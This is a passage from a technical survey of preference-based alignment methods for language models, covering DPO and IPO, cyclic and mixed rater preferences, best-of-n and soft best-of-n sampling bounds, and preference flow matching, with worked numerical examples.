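The problem is most severe for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO replaces $r(y)$ in the Bradley–Terry likelihood with the trained model's own log-ratio, $\beta\log(q(y)/p_0(y))$, so there is no separate reward model. Azar and colleagues prove that DPO has the same optimum as fitting the score and then tilting, whenever a best-fitting score exists. They argue that the two-stage procedure is safer in practice because developers regularise reward models,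 which keeps the fitted scores finite. They also used DPO to train a three-output model on one comparison of each pair, with one output winning both of its comparisons. DPO drove that output's probability to 1 at every penalty they tried.

Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), aims at the tilt by $b$. It minimises the average over recorded pairs of

$$\left(\log\frac{q(y^+)\,p_0(y^-)}{q(y^-)\,p_0(y^+)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^{2}.$$

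When every comparison of a pair favours the same output, IPO pulls the log-ratio toward the finite target $1/(2\beta)$. In the same three-output test, IPO stayed close to the base when the penalty was large. Azar and colleagues prove that the infinite-data version of the IPO loss has a unique minimum if the comparisons cover exactly the outputs that the base model can produce. If some output never appears in the comparisons, infinitely many models minimise the loss, because the loss constrains only the ratios between outputs that do appear.

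*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) studies an online version of IPO. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports that this version is equivalent to Nash-MD, an algorithm for the game-based approach described below. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that KL regularisation fails in both IPO and DPO, and that both methods can lower performance on tasks far from the preference data. It adds an explicit penalty for moving away from the reference model and reports less overfitting on tests of common-sense completion and mathematics. The target distribution in *Preference Alignment with Flow Matching* (2024) avoids infinite scores differently, by multiplying each base probability by $b(y)$ itself.

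### Cyclic preferences

A score ranks outputs in a single order, but majority preferences may not fit any single order. Koriyama and Liang (2026) give an example with three raters in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*. From worst to best, the first rater ranks three outputs 1, 2, 3, the second 3, 1, 2, and the third 2, 3, 1. Each rater is consistent, but two of the three prefer 2 to 1, two prefer 3 to 2, and two prefer 1 to 3. A score that reproduced these majorities would need $s(1) < s(2) < s(3) < s(1)$, which is impossible.

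With a uniform base, all three constructions give the outputs equal scores, so tilting changes nothing. With other bases, they produce a ranking that depends on which opponents are common. If the base probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the Borda scores are 0.483, 0.550 and 0.467. Output 2 leads because it beats the most common output. Tilting toward output 2 changes how common each opponent is, which can change the ranking, so repeated selection can cycle.

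Koriyama and Liang keep the comparisons in pairwise form. They start from a function $U(x,y)$ that is larger the more raters prefer $y$ to $x$, such as $\lambda(P(y\succ x)-\tfrac12)$. From a current output $x$, their procedure draws a new output $y$ with probability

$$K(x,y) = \frac{p_0(y)\,e^{U(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'}p_0(y')\,e^{U(x,y')}}.$$

Each step exponentially tilts the base toward outputs that raters prefer to the current one. Repeating the step gives a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on the current one. If $U(x,y) = g(x) + f(y)$, the factor $e^{g(x)}$ cancels, so the current output has no influence and one step gives the ordinary tilt by $f$.

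The distance of $U$ from this form measures how much a single score leaves out:

$$\|U\|_\oplus = \inf_{g,f}\;\sup_{x,y}\,\bigl|U(x,y)-g(x)-f(y)\bigr|.$$

The measure is 1/6 for the three raters at $\lambda = 1$, but it does not isolate cycles perfectly. Under an exact Bradley–Terry model, it is zero if $U$ is the log-odds, but it is usually slightly positive if $U$ is built from win probabilities, because the logistic function is curved.

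For any bounded $U$, Koriyama and Liang prove that the chain has a unique stationary distribution, one that a further step leaves unchanged. Each step multiplies the total variation distance from it by at most

$$\min\bigl(1-e^{-2\|U\|_\oplus},\;\|U\|_\oplus\bigr),$$

which is 1/6 in the example. The nearer the preferences are to a single score, the faster the chain settles.

Their result on the first two iterations also covers Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023. Nash learning treats alignment as a game between two models, each rewarded for winning comparisons against the other and penalized for KL divergence from the base. In the iteration that Koriyama and Liang study, each new model is the base tilted by average utility against the previous model.

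Let $f(y) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_0}[U(x,y)]$ be the average utility of $y$ against the base, and let $p_f$ be the base tilted by $f$, with weights $e^{f(y)}$. If $U$ is the log-odds, $f$ is the score $\ell$. If $U = \lambda(P-\tfrac12)$, then $f$ is $\lambda b$ up to a constant, so $p_f$ is the Borda tilt of strength $\lambda$. The theorem assumes that $U$ is bounded, that $U(x,y) = -U(y,x)$, and that $\|U\|_\oplus$ is small. After one iteration, both methods give $p_f$ up to an error that shrinks faster than $\|U\|_\oplus$. From the second iteration on, both give, to the same accuracy,

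$$q_t(y) \approx p_f(y)\Bigl(1 + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_f}\bigl[U(x,y) + f(x) - f(y)\bigr]\Bigr).$$

The bracket is the part of the comparison between $x$ and $y$ that their average scores do not predict. An output gains if it does better against the tilted model than its record against the base would suggest. The correction does not depend on $t$, so two iterations capture the leading effect of non-transitive preferences. In a simulation with 20 outputs and a small random pairwise component, the two methods gave nearly the same result, and the formula accurately predicted how they differed from the tilt.

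These theorems describe how fast the process converges and how far the result is from an ordinary tilt, but they do not establish that raters prefer the final model. For the three raters and a uniform base, both methods return the uniform distribution. The chain can still help an individual who keeps asking for a better answer. If the first rater draws from the uniform distribution until output 3 appears, this takes three draws on average. It takes two if each new draw is instead the output that most raters prefer to the current one. Koriyama and Liang leave a practical implementation to future work.

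### Raters who want different things

A mixed population can mislead a score without any cycle. Suppose a model produces outputs G and H equally often. G is worth 1 to 60% of raters and nothing to the rest, while H is worth 10 to the other 40% and nothing to the first group. Every rater picks the output they like better, so G wins 60% of comparisons, and all three constructions rank it first. Yet the average benefit is 0.6 for G and 4 for H. Tilting by the Bradley–Terry score gives:

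| $\lambda$ | Probability of G | Win rate | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 2.30 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.510 | 1.96 |
| 5 | 0.884 | 0.538 | 1.00 |
| $\to\infty$ | 1 | 0.550 | 0.60 |

The dominance theorem still holds for the score, and the win rate rises as guaranteed, but average benefit falls at every step. More comparisons cannot correct this, because raters would make the same choices if G were worth 10 to its supporters and H only 1 to the others.

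Siththaranjan and colleagues treat this as a case of hidden context, meaning anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the score's inputs. Their example is an assistant for college applicants. Most of its customers have high incomes, and most prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training removes advice that matters greatly to a minority. Their theorem on the Borda ranking covers raters who always choose what they like better, as in the G and H case. They also show that raters who understand the rule can gain by misreporting their preferences.

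Noise can help here, because a rater who cares more makes fewer mistakes. If each rater instead followed a personal Bradley–Terry model, G's supporters would choose it 73% of the time and H's supporters would almost never err. H would then win 56% of comparisons, and a tilt would raise average benefit. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much benefit a method can lose under this kind of noise. They assume utilities between 0 and 1 and raters who prefer $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(\kappa(u(y)-u(y')))$. (They write β for κ, which is unrelated to the KL coefficient.) A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio, as data become unlimited, of the best attainable average utility to the average utility that the method achieves. The central quantity is

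$$\rho(\kappa) = \frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}.$$

If each rater supplies one comparison and there are many possible outputs, no method can guarantee a distortion below $\rho(\kappa)$. The proof resembles the G and H case. A small minority values one output highly, and the majority slightly prefers all the others. The group sizes are chosen so that raters split evenly on every pair, so no method can tell from the data which output is the valuable one. With several comparisons per rater, the same limit holds for any method that gives an output that loses to all the others no more than an equal share of the probability.

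Above this floor, the methods differ:

| Setting | Bradley–Terry fit, then optimisation (or DPO) | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on KL divergence | Above $\rho(\kappa)$, at most $\rho(\kappa)^2$ | $\rho(\kappa)$ |
| KL limit | Can grow exponentially in $\kappa$ | $\rho(\kappa)$ |
| KL limit, correlated choice of pairs | Unbounded at any $\kappa$ | $\rho(\kappa)$ |

The first two rows assume that both outputs in a pair come independently from one distribution. The exponential case needs at least three outputs and a mismatch between that distribution and the base model. In that case, most comparisons involve an output that the base model almost never produces, so the fitted score is accurate for that output but ranks the two common ones in the wrong order. The KL limit then restricts the choice to those two. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can be when the pairs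 come from the base model, as the constructions above assume.

Their proof for Nash learning is short. At equilibrium, the model wins at least half its comparisons against any rival within the KL limit, including the rival with the highest average utility. Writing $\bar u$ for average utility, straight-line bounds on the logistic function give

$$P(y\succ y') - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \kappa\left(\frac{\bar u(y)}{4} - \frac{\sigma(\kappa)-\frac12}{\kappa}\,\bar u(y')\right).$$

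Averaging over the two models makes the left side non-negative, and rearranging then shows that the ratio of their utilities is at most $\rho(\kappa)$. The same bound holds if a KL penalty replaces the limit, but only in comparison with rival models that are no further from the base.

Gölz and colleagues illustrate the guarantee with raters who choose the worst possible output over the best 1% of the time. This gives $\kappa \approx 4.6$ and a distortion of at most 2.34 for Nash learning. But distortion compares a method with the best attainable model, so a low value does not imply improvement on the base model. In the G and H case, the unmodified base model already has a ratio of 4/2.3 = 1.74, which is below 2.34. The guarantee also weakens as raters become more consistent. With benefits rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, G wins the majority once $\kappa$ exceeds about 16. Nash learning without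 a KL limit then also chooses G, giving a ratio of 6.7, which is within the bound of about 8.

If raters are perfectly consistent, we therefore need more than their choices to recover average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that least-squares regression on numerical utilities converges to the average utility of each output. This would put H first, but it requires people to report intensities on a common scale. For data that contain only choices, they propose estimating a distribution of scores for each output. They used this method to detect that a dataset mixed judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. Penalising outputs with widely spread scores also made the learned preferences less likely to favour responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training.

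## Sampling several outputs and keeping the best

Best-of-$n$ shifts probability toward high-scoring outputs without computing a normalising constant. A developer draws $n$ outputs independently from the base model, scores them and returns the one with the highest score, breaking ties at random. This doesn't change the model's parameters or need access to its probabilities, but each answer requires generating $n$ outputs.

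### The distribution of the winning output

Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a single base draw scores at most $s(y)$, and let $F^-(y)$ be the probability that it scores strictly less. All $n$ draws score at most $s(y)$ with probability $F(y)^n$, and all of them score strictly less with probability $F^-(y)^n$. The difference is the probability that the highest score equals $s(y)$. If no other output has that score, best-of-n returns $y$ with probability

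$$p^{(n)}(y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n.$$

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula for a finite set of outputs with distinct scores. When several outputs tie, random tie-breaking divides the probability among them in proportion to their base probabilities.

In the four-output example, $F$ is 0.50, 0.80, 0.95 and 1 for A, B, C and D. Best-of-2 therefore returns A with probability 0.50² = 0.25 and B with probability 0.80² − 0.50² = 0.39.

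| $n$ | A | B | C | D | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5000 | 0.3000 | 0.1500 | 0.0500 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.2500 | 0.3900 | 0.2625 | 0.0975 | 1.208 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.3471 | 0.4049 | 0.1855 | 1.713 |
| 16 | 0.0000 | 0.0281 | 0.4120 | 0.5599 | 2.532 |
| 100 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0059 | 0.9941 | 2.994 |

Best-of-n is itself a tilt. Dividing $p^{(n)}(y)$ by the base probability $F(y) - F^-(y)$ gives the weight

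$$\frac{F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n}{F(y)-F^-(y)} = \sum_{j=0}^{n-1} F(y)^{\,n-1-j}\,F^-(y)^{\,j},$$

which rises with the score, so best-of-n stochastically dominates the base model. The weights use only the order of the scores. If D scored 300 instead of 3, its probability under best-of-n would be the same, whereas an exponential tilt would put almost everything on D.

### Win rate and KL divergence

Suppose first that scores vary continuously, so that ties never occur. Write $u = F(y)$ for an output's percentile among base draws. For a base draw, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. The highest of $n$ such percentiles is below $u$ with probability $u^n$, so its density is $nu^{n-1}$. A judge who always prefers the higher score prefers an output at percentile $u$ to a fresh base draw with probability $u$, which gives

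$$\mathrm{Win}(p^{(n)}) = \int_0^1 u \cdot n u^{n-1}\,du = \frac{n}{n+1}.$$

Symmetry gives the same answer. Of $n+1$ independent draws, $n$ belong to best-of-n and one to the base model, and each is equally likely to be the highest. The KL divergence follows from the same density:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^{(n)}\,\|\,p_0) = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\bigl(n u^{n-1}\bigr)\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The formulas are convenient because neither depends on the base model or the score. But Beirami and colleagues prove that both are only upper bounds when outputs are discrete, as they are in language models, to which many papers applied the KL formula.

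We can see why by giving each draw a random number from its output's percentile interval, which is 0 to 0.50 for A, 0.50 to 0.80 for B, and so on. Keeping the highest number also keeps the best output, and the numbers follow the continuous formulas exactly. The output alone carries less information than the number, and discarding information can never increase a KL divergence. The win rate also falls because, when best-of-n and the base model return the same output, the tie counts as half a win, although best-of-n's number would be higher more than half the time.

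| $n$ | KL from base | $\log n - (n-1)/n$ | Win rate | $n/(n+1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.141 | 0.193 | 0.641 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 0.566 | 0.636 | 0.776 | 0.800 |
| 16 | 1.702 | 1.835 | 0.925 | 0.941 |
| 100 | 2.953 | 3.615 | 0.974 | 0.990 |

As $n$ grows, the KL formula increases without limit, but the true divergence in the example cannot exceed 2.996, the same upper bound as for the exponential tilt. The win rate cannot exceed 0.975, because the base model also produces D in one draw out of twenty, which results in a tie.

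The error depends on the probability that two base draws coincide, $\sum_y p_0(y)^2$. Beirami and colleagues show that the KL formula overshoots by at most $2n(n-1)$ times this probability, and the win-rate formula by at most $(n-1)/2$ times it. If no output is more likely than one in a million, the errors at $n = 10$ are at most 0.00018 for the KL formula and 0.0000045 for the win-rate formula. The formulas are therefore accurate at moderate $n$ for long, varied responses, but may not be for short answers.

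A tighter bound is available to anyone who knows the base probability $\varepsilon$ of the best output:

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n\Bigl(\log n + (n-1)\log(1-\varepsilon) - \tfrac{n-1}{n}\Bigr) + \bigl(1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\bigr)\log\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varepsilon}.$$

At $n = 100$ this gives 2.963 for the example, close to the true 2.953. In practice nobody knows which output is best, so Beirami and colleagues instead use the probability of the output that best-of-n returned. They conjecture, but have not proved, that the result is still an upper bound on average. Tens of thousands of random numerical tests are consistent with the conjecture.

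They also measured KL against $n$ for Google's Gemma 9B language model on four prompts hand-picked from a public set of instructions. They scored responses by likelihood in one test and by brevity in another. On prompts with few plausible answers, such as a question about the capital of France, the standard formula was well above their estimate even at $n \approx 20$. Four chosen prompts cannot show how common such errors are. But the formula's errors are always overestimates, so published curves that use it overstate the KL of best-of-n.

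### No output gains more than a factor of n

Best-of-n can return an output only if at least one of the $n$ draws produced it. Hence

$$p^{(n)}(y) \;\le\; 1-(1-p_0(y))^n \;\le\; n\,p_0(y).$$

D's probability rises by a factor of 1.95 under best-of-2 and 3.71 under best-of-4. The exponential tilt at $\lambda = 1$ multiplies it by 5.86, so no best-of-n with fewer than six draws could match that, and in fact it takes seven. An output that the base model produces once in a million draws appears at most once in ten thousand under best-of-100, however high its score. This also limits how far a faulty score can promote a bad output, although the limit loosens as $n$ grows. (Repeated rounds of selection and retraining can exceed the cap, because each round starts from a new base model.)

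There is no comparable limit on how much best-of-n can lower the probability of low-scoring outputs. A's probability is $0.5^n$, which falls exponentially as $n$ grows, so best-of-n removes the worst outputs faster than it promotes the best ones.

A developer can also keep drawing until an output reaches a chosen score. If a base draw reaches it with probability $w$, this rule takes $1/w$ draws on average and has a KL divergence of $\log(1/w)$. With a threshold of 2 in the example, it takes five draws on average and yields an average score of 2.25, at a divergence of 1.609. Best-of-5 averages only 1.87, but best-of-14 averages 2.47 at a divergence of 1.588. The threshold rule therefore needs fewer draws to reach a given average score, while best-of-n achieves a higher average score at a similar divergence. Beirami and colleagues reach the same conclusion.

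### Best-of-n against the exponential tilt

Best-of-4 has an average score of 1.713 at a divergence of 0.566. The exponential tilt at $\lambda = 1$ does better on both counts, with 1.763 at 0.531. The tilt has the best average score attainable at its divergence, and the shortfall identity for $J$ gives its lead over any other distribution $q$ with that divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_\lambda}[s] - \mathbb{E}_q[s] = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\lambda) \;\ge\; 0.$$

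The tilt with a divergence of 0.566 has $\lambda \approx 1.03$ and an average score of 1.797, so best-of-4's average score is 0.084 lower. Yang and colleagues point out that the identity also implies that a method that nearly matches the tilt's average score at the same divergence must have nearly the same distribution as the tilt.

The comparison changes if win rate is the goal. Best-of-4 wins 77.6% of comparisons with the base, while the tilt with the same divergence wins 76.7%. The highest win rate attainable at that divergence is 77.8%, achieved by tilting by $u$, each output's probability of beating a base draw. For continuous scores, best-of-n has weights proportional to $u^{n-1} = e^{(n-1)\log u}$, so it tilts by $\log u$ instead of $u$. When $n$ is large, nearly all the probability lies close to $u = 1$, where $\log u \approx u - 1$ and the two tilts almost agree. Beirami and colleagues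 also found nearly identical curves of win rate against KL for a toy model whose three outputs had base probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1.

Best-of-n can also coincide exactly with the exponential tilt by $s$. With continuous scores, this requires $(n-1)\log F$ to be a straight line in the score. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that the two distributions are equal if and only if

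$$\Pr_{p_0}(s \le t) = \exp\!\left(\frac{\lambda\,(t-b)}{n-1}\right) \quad\text{for } t \le b,$$

where $b$ is the highest score. The scores must thin out exponentially below the maximum. Balasundaram and Rameshwar also consider a discrete version with $d$ equally likely outputs. For $n \ge 4$, the divergence of best-of-n from the tilt is then about $n/(8(n-2)d^2)$, or 0.000025 for best-of-4 with 100 outputs.

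Their exact result assumes that independent draws never share a score, so it doesn't cover binary scores (0 or 1). With binary scores, best-of-$n$ always matches an exponential tilt exactly, because any increasing weight on two score levels amounts to an exponential one. For example, if a model is right 10% of the time, best-of-22 raises its accuracy to 90%, which is equivalent to an exponential tilt with $\lambda \approx 4.4$.

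Yang and colleagues prove a more general equivalence for long sequences. They assume that the model draws each of $m$ tokens independently from one fixed distribution, that every token has at least some minimum probability, and that the score is a sum over tokens. Both methods have a KL budget of $m\delta$, which best-of-n meets by using $n = e^{m\delta}$ draws. The result is

$$\frac{1}{m}\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p^{(n)}\,\|\,p_\lambda\bigr) \to 0 \quad\text{as } m \to \infty.$$

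The base model generates a sequence whose token frequencies diverge from the base by $\delta$ with probability roughly $e^{-m\delta}$, so finding one takes about $e^{m\delta}$ draws. The highest-scoring sequences that this many draws are likely to produce have the same token frequencies as the tilted distribution.

Real language models do not draw tokens independently. Balasundaram and Rameshwar obtain the same limit when each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones and the score is a sum of local contributions. The score a reward model gives to a whole response may not be such a sum.

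Both theorems also divide the divergence by the response length $m$. A total divergence that grew like $\sqrt{m}$ would satisfy them, so the two distributions over whole responses could still become increasingly different as responses lengthen. The required $n$ is also enormous. At $\delta = 0.1$, it is about 22,000 for 100 tokens and $10^{43}$ for 1,000. With a fixed $n$, the gain per token approaches zero as responses lengthen. If token scores lie between 0 and 1, a bound in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Verdun et al., 2025) implies that best-of-100 on 1,000 independent tokens has less than a 1% chance of raising the average token score by more than 0.07.

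Numerical tests are more encouraging for small $n$. Yang and colleagues generated random base distributions and scores and compared best-of-n with the tilt at the same KL budget. With more than 1,000 possible outputs, the divergence between the two stayed at or below 0.01 for every $n$ up to 1,000. With fewer than ten possible outputs, it stayed below 0.5. However, unlike random scores, a trained reward model's scores may well be related to the base probabilities.

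### Soft best-of-n

Best-of-n offers only a coarse choice of tilt, since $n$ must be a whole number. Soft best-of-n, which Verdun and colleagues introduced, adds a second setting. It draws $n$ outputs as before but returns the $i$-th with probability

$$\frac{e^{\lambda s(y_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^n e^{\lambda s(y_j)}}.$$

At $\lambda = 0$ it returns a random draw, and as $\lambda$ grows with $n$ fixed it approaches ordinary best-of-n. If instead $n$ grows with $\lambda$ fixed, it approaches the exponential tilt. The probability of returning $y$ is

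$$p_{n,\lambda}(y) = p_0(y)\,e^{\lambda s(y)}\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{n}{e^{\lambda s(y)} + \sum_{j=2}^{n} e^{\lambda s(Y_j)}}\right],$$

where $Y_2,\dots,Y_n$ are the other draws. For large $n$, the denominator divided by $n$ is close to $Z(\lambda)$, which gives the tilt. Because the average of a reciprocal is at least the reciprocal of the average, the expectation has a simple lower bound, from which Verdun and colleagues obtain

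$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\lambda\,\|\,p_{n,\lambda}) \le \log\!\left(1+\frac{V}{n}\right), \qquad V = \frac{Z(2\lambda)}{Z(\lambda)^2} - 1.$$

(They write λ for a temperature, which is 1/λ here.) The quantity $V$ is the variance of the weights divided by their squared mean, so convergence is slow when a few rare outputs have very large weights.

In the example at $\lambda = 1$, $V$ is 1.64. The bound is 0.600 for $n = 2$ and 0.344 for $n = 4$, while the exact divergences are 0.261 and 0.105. Verdun and colleagues say that the rate of $1/n$ cannot be improved in general, but it can be for a fixed finite set of outputs. Each output's probability then has a relative error of order $1/n$, and KL divergence depends on the square of small relative errors, so the divergence shrinks like $1/n^2$. At $n = 100$, the exact divergence is about 0.0002, compared with a bound of 0.016.

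The average score converges more slowly. For scores between 0 and 1, Verdun and colleagues show that soft best-of-n falls short of the tilt's average by at most a fraction $M/(M+n)$, where $M = e^{\lambda}/Z(\lambda) - 1$. If we rescale the example's scores to this range and triple $\lambda$ to compensate, $M$ is 4.86. At $n = 4$, the bound is 55% and the actual shortfall is 25%. On the original scale, soft best-of-n averages 1.315 and the tilt averages 1.763.

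Soft best-of-n also stays closer to the base model than the tilt does. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) proves that $\mathrm{KL}(p_{n,\lambda}\,\|\,p_0) \le \mathrm{KL}(p_\lambda\,\|\,p_0)$ for every $n$ if the right-hand side is finite. For soft best-of-4 in the example, the two sides are 0.180 and 0.531. An earlier bound by Aminian and colleagues, which uses only the range of the scores, gives 1.247 and rises toward 3 as $n$ grows.

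A developer can estimate the divergence of soft best-of-n from the base model using only the selection probabilities. If $a_i$ is the probability of returning the $i$-th draw, the average of $\sum_i a_i \log(n a_i)$ over many batches bounds this divergence from above. Phan and colleagues show that this average exceeds the tilt's divergence from the base model by less than $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, even if the scores have no upper limit.

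The extra draws improve the trade-off between score and KL divergence. Soft best-of-4 has a divergence of 0.180, and its average score is 0.007 below the highest attainable at that divergence. Best-of-2 has a divergence of 0.141, and its average score is 0.046 below the highest attainable at that divergence.

Soft best-of-2 at $\lambda = 1$ also describes how people produce preference data. When a Bradley–Terry rater with scores $s$ picks one of two base draws, the choice follows the soft selection rule exactly, so the chosen outputs have the distribution $2\,p_0(y)\,b(y)$, where $b$ is the Borda score. In the example, this gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.351, 0.337, 0.224 and 0.088. *Preference Alignment with Flow Matching* targets the same distribution, but reaches it by moving rejected outputs instead of discarding them.

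## Flowing rejected outputs toward preferred ones

*Preference Alignment with Flow Matching* (Kim et al., 2024) introduced preference flow matching, which learns from pairs of outputs how to turn the rejected one into the preferred one, then applies the same change to new outputs. It needs samples from the base model but no access to its parameters, and it doesn't fit a reward model. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that avoiding a reward model may make training more stable. The method moves outputs through a continuous space, so it suits images and robot movements better than text, which a developer must first encode as fixed-length vectors.

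### Training the flow

Flow matching, which Lipman and colleagues proposed in 2022, trains a neural network to carry samples from one distribution to another. The network learns a velocity field $g_t(y)$, the direction and speed at which a point at position $y$ should move at time $t$. For preferences, the procedure has four steps:

1. Draw two outputs from the base model for the same query.
2. Ask a rater which is better, and record the loser $y^-$ and the winner $y^+$.
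3. After collecting many pairs, train the network to predict the displacement $y^+ - y^-$ from a point on the line between the two outputs.
4. To generate an answer, draw a new output from the base model and move it along the learned velocities from $t=0$ to $t=1$.

The third step minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl\|g_t(y_t) - (y^+ - y^-)\bigr\|^2, \qquad y_t = (1-t)\,y^- + t\,y^+,$$

with $t$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. (Kim and colleagues also add Gaussian noise to $y_t$.) The lines of many pairs can pass through the same point, and the best prediction there is their average displacement, $g_t(y) = \mathbb{E}[y^+ - y^- \mid y_t = y]$.

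Following these averages carries the losers' distribution to the winners'. For any smooth function $h$,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}[h(y_t)] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla h(y_t)\cdot(y^+-y^-)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla h(y_t)\cdot g_t(y_t)\bigr].$$

The distribution of points that move with the velocity field obeys the same equation as the distribution of $y_t$. If the points start with the distribution of rejected outputs, they therefore have the same distribution as $y_t$ at every time and end with the distribution of preferred outputs. This assumes that the network has learned the field exactly and that the field is smooth enough to give each starting point a single path. A rejected output need not end at the preferred output it was paired with.

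### The winners' distribution

The Borda score $b(y)$, an output's probability of beating a base draw, averages one half over the base model, so the winners and losers have the distributions

$$p_+(y) = 2\,p_0(y)\,b(y), \qquad p_-(y) = 2\,p_0(y)\,(1-b(y)).$$

Theorem 4.1 of Kim and colleagues identifies the objective that $p_+$ maximises. For any distribution $q$ for which the terms are finite,

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log b(y)] - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0) = \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log\frac{p_0(y)\,b(y)}{q(y)}\right] = -\log 2 - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_+).$$

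The last divergence is zero only when $q = p_+$, so $p_+$ is the unique maximiser. The left side is the KL-regularised objective with score $\log b$ and $\beta = 1$. A developer cannot choose a different $\beta$, because the comparisons fix the strength of the tilt. Kim and colleagues can strengthen it only by repeating the procedure.

The objective stays bounded when one output always wins, because $\log b$ never exceeds zero. But a fixed, bounded tilt also limits the improvement. Since $b$ is at most 1, no output's probability can more than double. The win rate of $p_+$ against the base is $2\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[b^2]$, which is twice the probability that one base draw beats two others. At most one of three draws can beat both others, so the probability of one particular draw doing so is at most one third, and the win rate is at most two thirds. In the four-output example with a Bradley–Terry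 rater, $p_+$ raises the average score from 0.75 to 1.05 and wins 56% of comparisons against the base.

When the rater always prefers the higher score, $p_+$ is exactly the distribution of best-of-2. Here $b = (F + F^-)/2$, with $F$ and $F^-$ as in the previous section, and multiplying $b$ by $2p_0 = 2(F - F^-)$ gives the best-of-2 formula, $F^2 - (F^-)^2$. A perfectly trained flow that starts from losers can therefore achieve no more than drawing two outputs and keeping the better one.

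### Starting from the base model instead of the losers

The theorem describes where the flow takes rejected outputs, but the algorithm applies the flow to fresh samples from the base model. Obtaining rejected outputs would require comparing two outputs each time, and the winner of that comparison would already be a sample from $p_+$.

Kim and colleagues justify the substitution with a condition on supports, the regions where each distribution has positive probability. They argue that if winners can occur wherever losers can, every base sample had some chance of being a loser, so the flow is defined there and still produces $p_+$. The claim that the flow is defined there is reasonable, but it does not follow that the flow produces $p_+$. A flow's final distribution depends on how often it starts from each point, and good points are more common among base samples than among losers.

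The base model is an equal mixture of the winners' distribution $p_+$ and the losers' distribution $p_-$, so $p_0 = \tfrac12 p_+ + \tfrac12 p_-$. Let $\phi$ be the map from starting points to endpoints. Applying $\phi$ to base samples turns the losing half into $p_+$, as intended, but it also moves the winning half, which already had the right distribution. The result equals $p_+$ only if $\phi$ leaves the winners' distribution unchanged.

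We can calculate the effect exactly when each output is a single number, its quality rank, uniform between 0 and 1, and the rater always prefers the higher rank. The losers have density $2(1-u)$ and the winners have density $2u$. Both occupy the whole interval, so the support condition holds. Every loser–winner pair with the loser ranked below the winner is equally likely, and averaging the displacements at each point $x$ gives

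$$g_t(x) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1-x}{2(1-t)} & \text{if } x > t,\\[2ex] \dfrac{x}{2t} & \text{if } x \le t.\end{cases}$$

An output that starts at rank $u$ first follows $1 - x = (1-u)\sqrt{1-t}$. It meets the line $x = t$ at time $2u - u^2$, and from then on its rank grows in proportion to $\sqrt{t}$. It finishes at

$$\phi(u) = \sqrt{2u-u^2}.$$

A median output, for instance, rises to 0.866. The win rate against the base is the average final rank, which is $\int_0^1 \sqrt{2u-u^2}\,du = \pi/4 \approx 0.785$. The density of the final distribution at $\phi(u)$ is $1/\phi'(u)$, so its KL divergence from the base is

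$$-\int_0^1 \log\phi'(u)\,du = -\int_0^1 \log\frac{1-u}{\sqrt{2u-u^2}}\,du = \log 2 \approx 0.693.$$

| Distribution | Win rate | KL from base |
|---|---|---|
| Target $p_+$ (best-of-2) | 0.667 | 0.193 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.800 | 0.636 |
| Flow applied to base samples | 0.785 | 0.693 |
| Highest win rate at the flow's KL | 0.815 | 0.693 |

The flow overshoots its target, $p_+$. It wins more often than $p_+$ but moves more than three times as far from the base. Best-of-4 has a higher win rate than the flow at a lower divergence, though the flow needs only one base draw per answer and no rater. The target at most doubles an output's probability, but the flow can exceed that limit. The top 1% of ranks receives 14% of the flow's outputs, compared with 2% under $p_+$. If the raters' favourites are bad in a way that raters miss, the flow promotes them much more strongly than the theorem suggests.

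Real outputs have many dimensions, and many different maps carry the losers to the winners. Some protection remains if the rater still always prefers the higher-ranked output and ties never occur. Take all the starting outputs that a map sends above rank $\tau$, and let $m$ be their probability under the base model. Their probability under $p_-$ must be $1-\tau^2$, the winners' probability of a rank above $\tau$. Losers are most common at low ranks, so outputs with total base probability $m$ make up at least $m^2$ and at most $1-(1-m)^2$ of the losers. Solving these two inequalities for $m$ gives

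$$1-\tau \;\le\; \Pr(\text{final rank} > \tau) \;\le\; \sqrt{1-\tau^2}.$$

The lower limit is the base model's own probability, so any exact map from losers to winners turns base samples into outputs whose distribution stochastically dominates the base's. The one-dimensional flow reaches the upper limit at every threshold.

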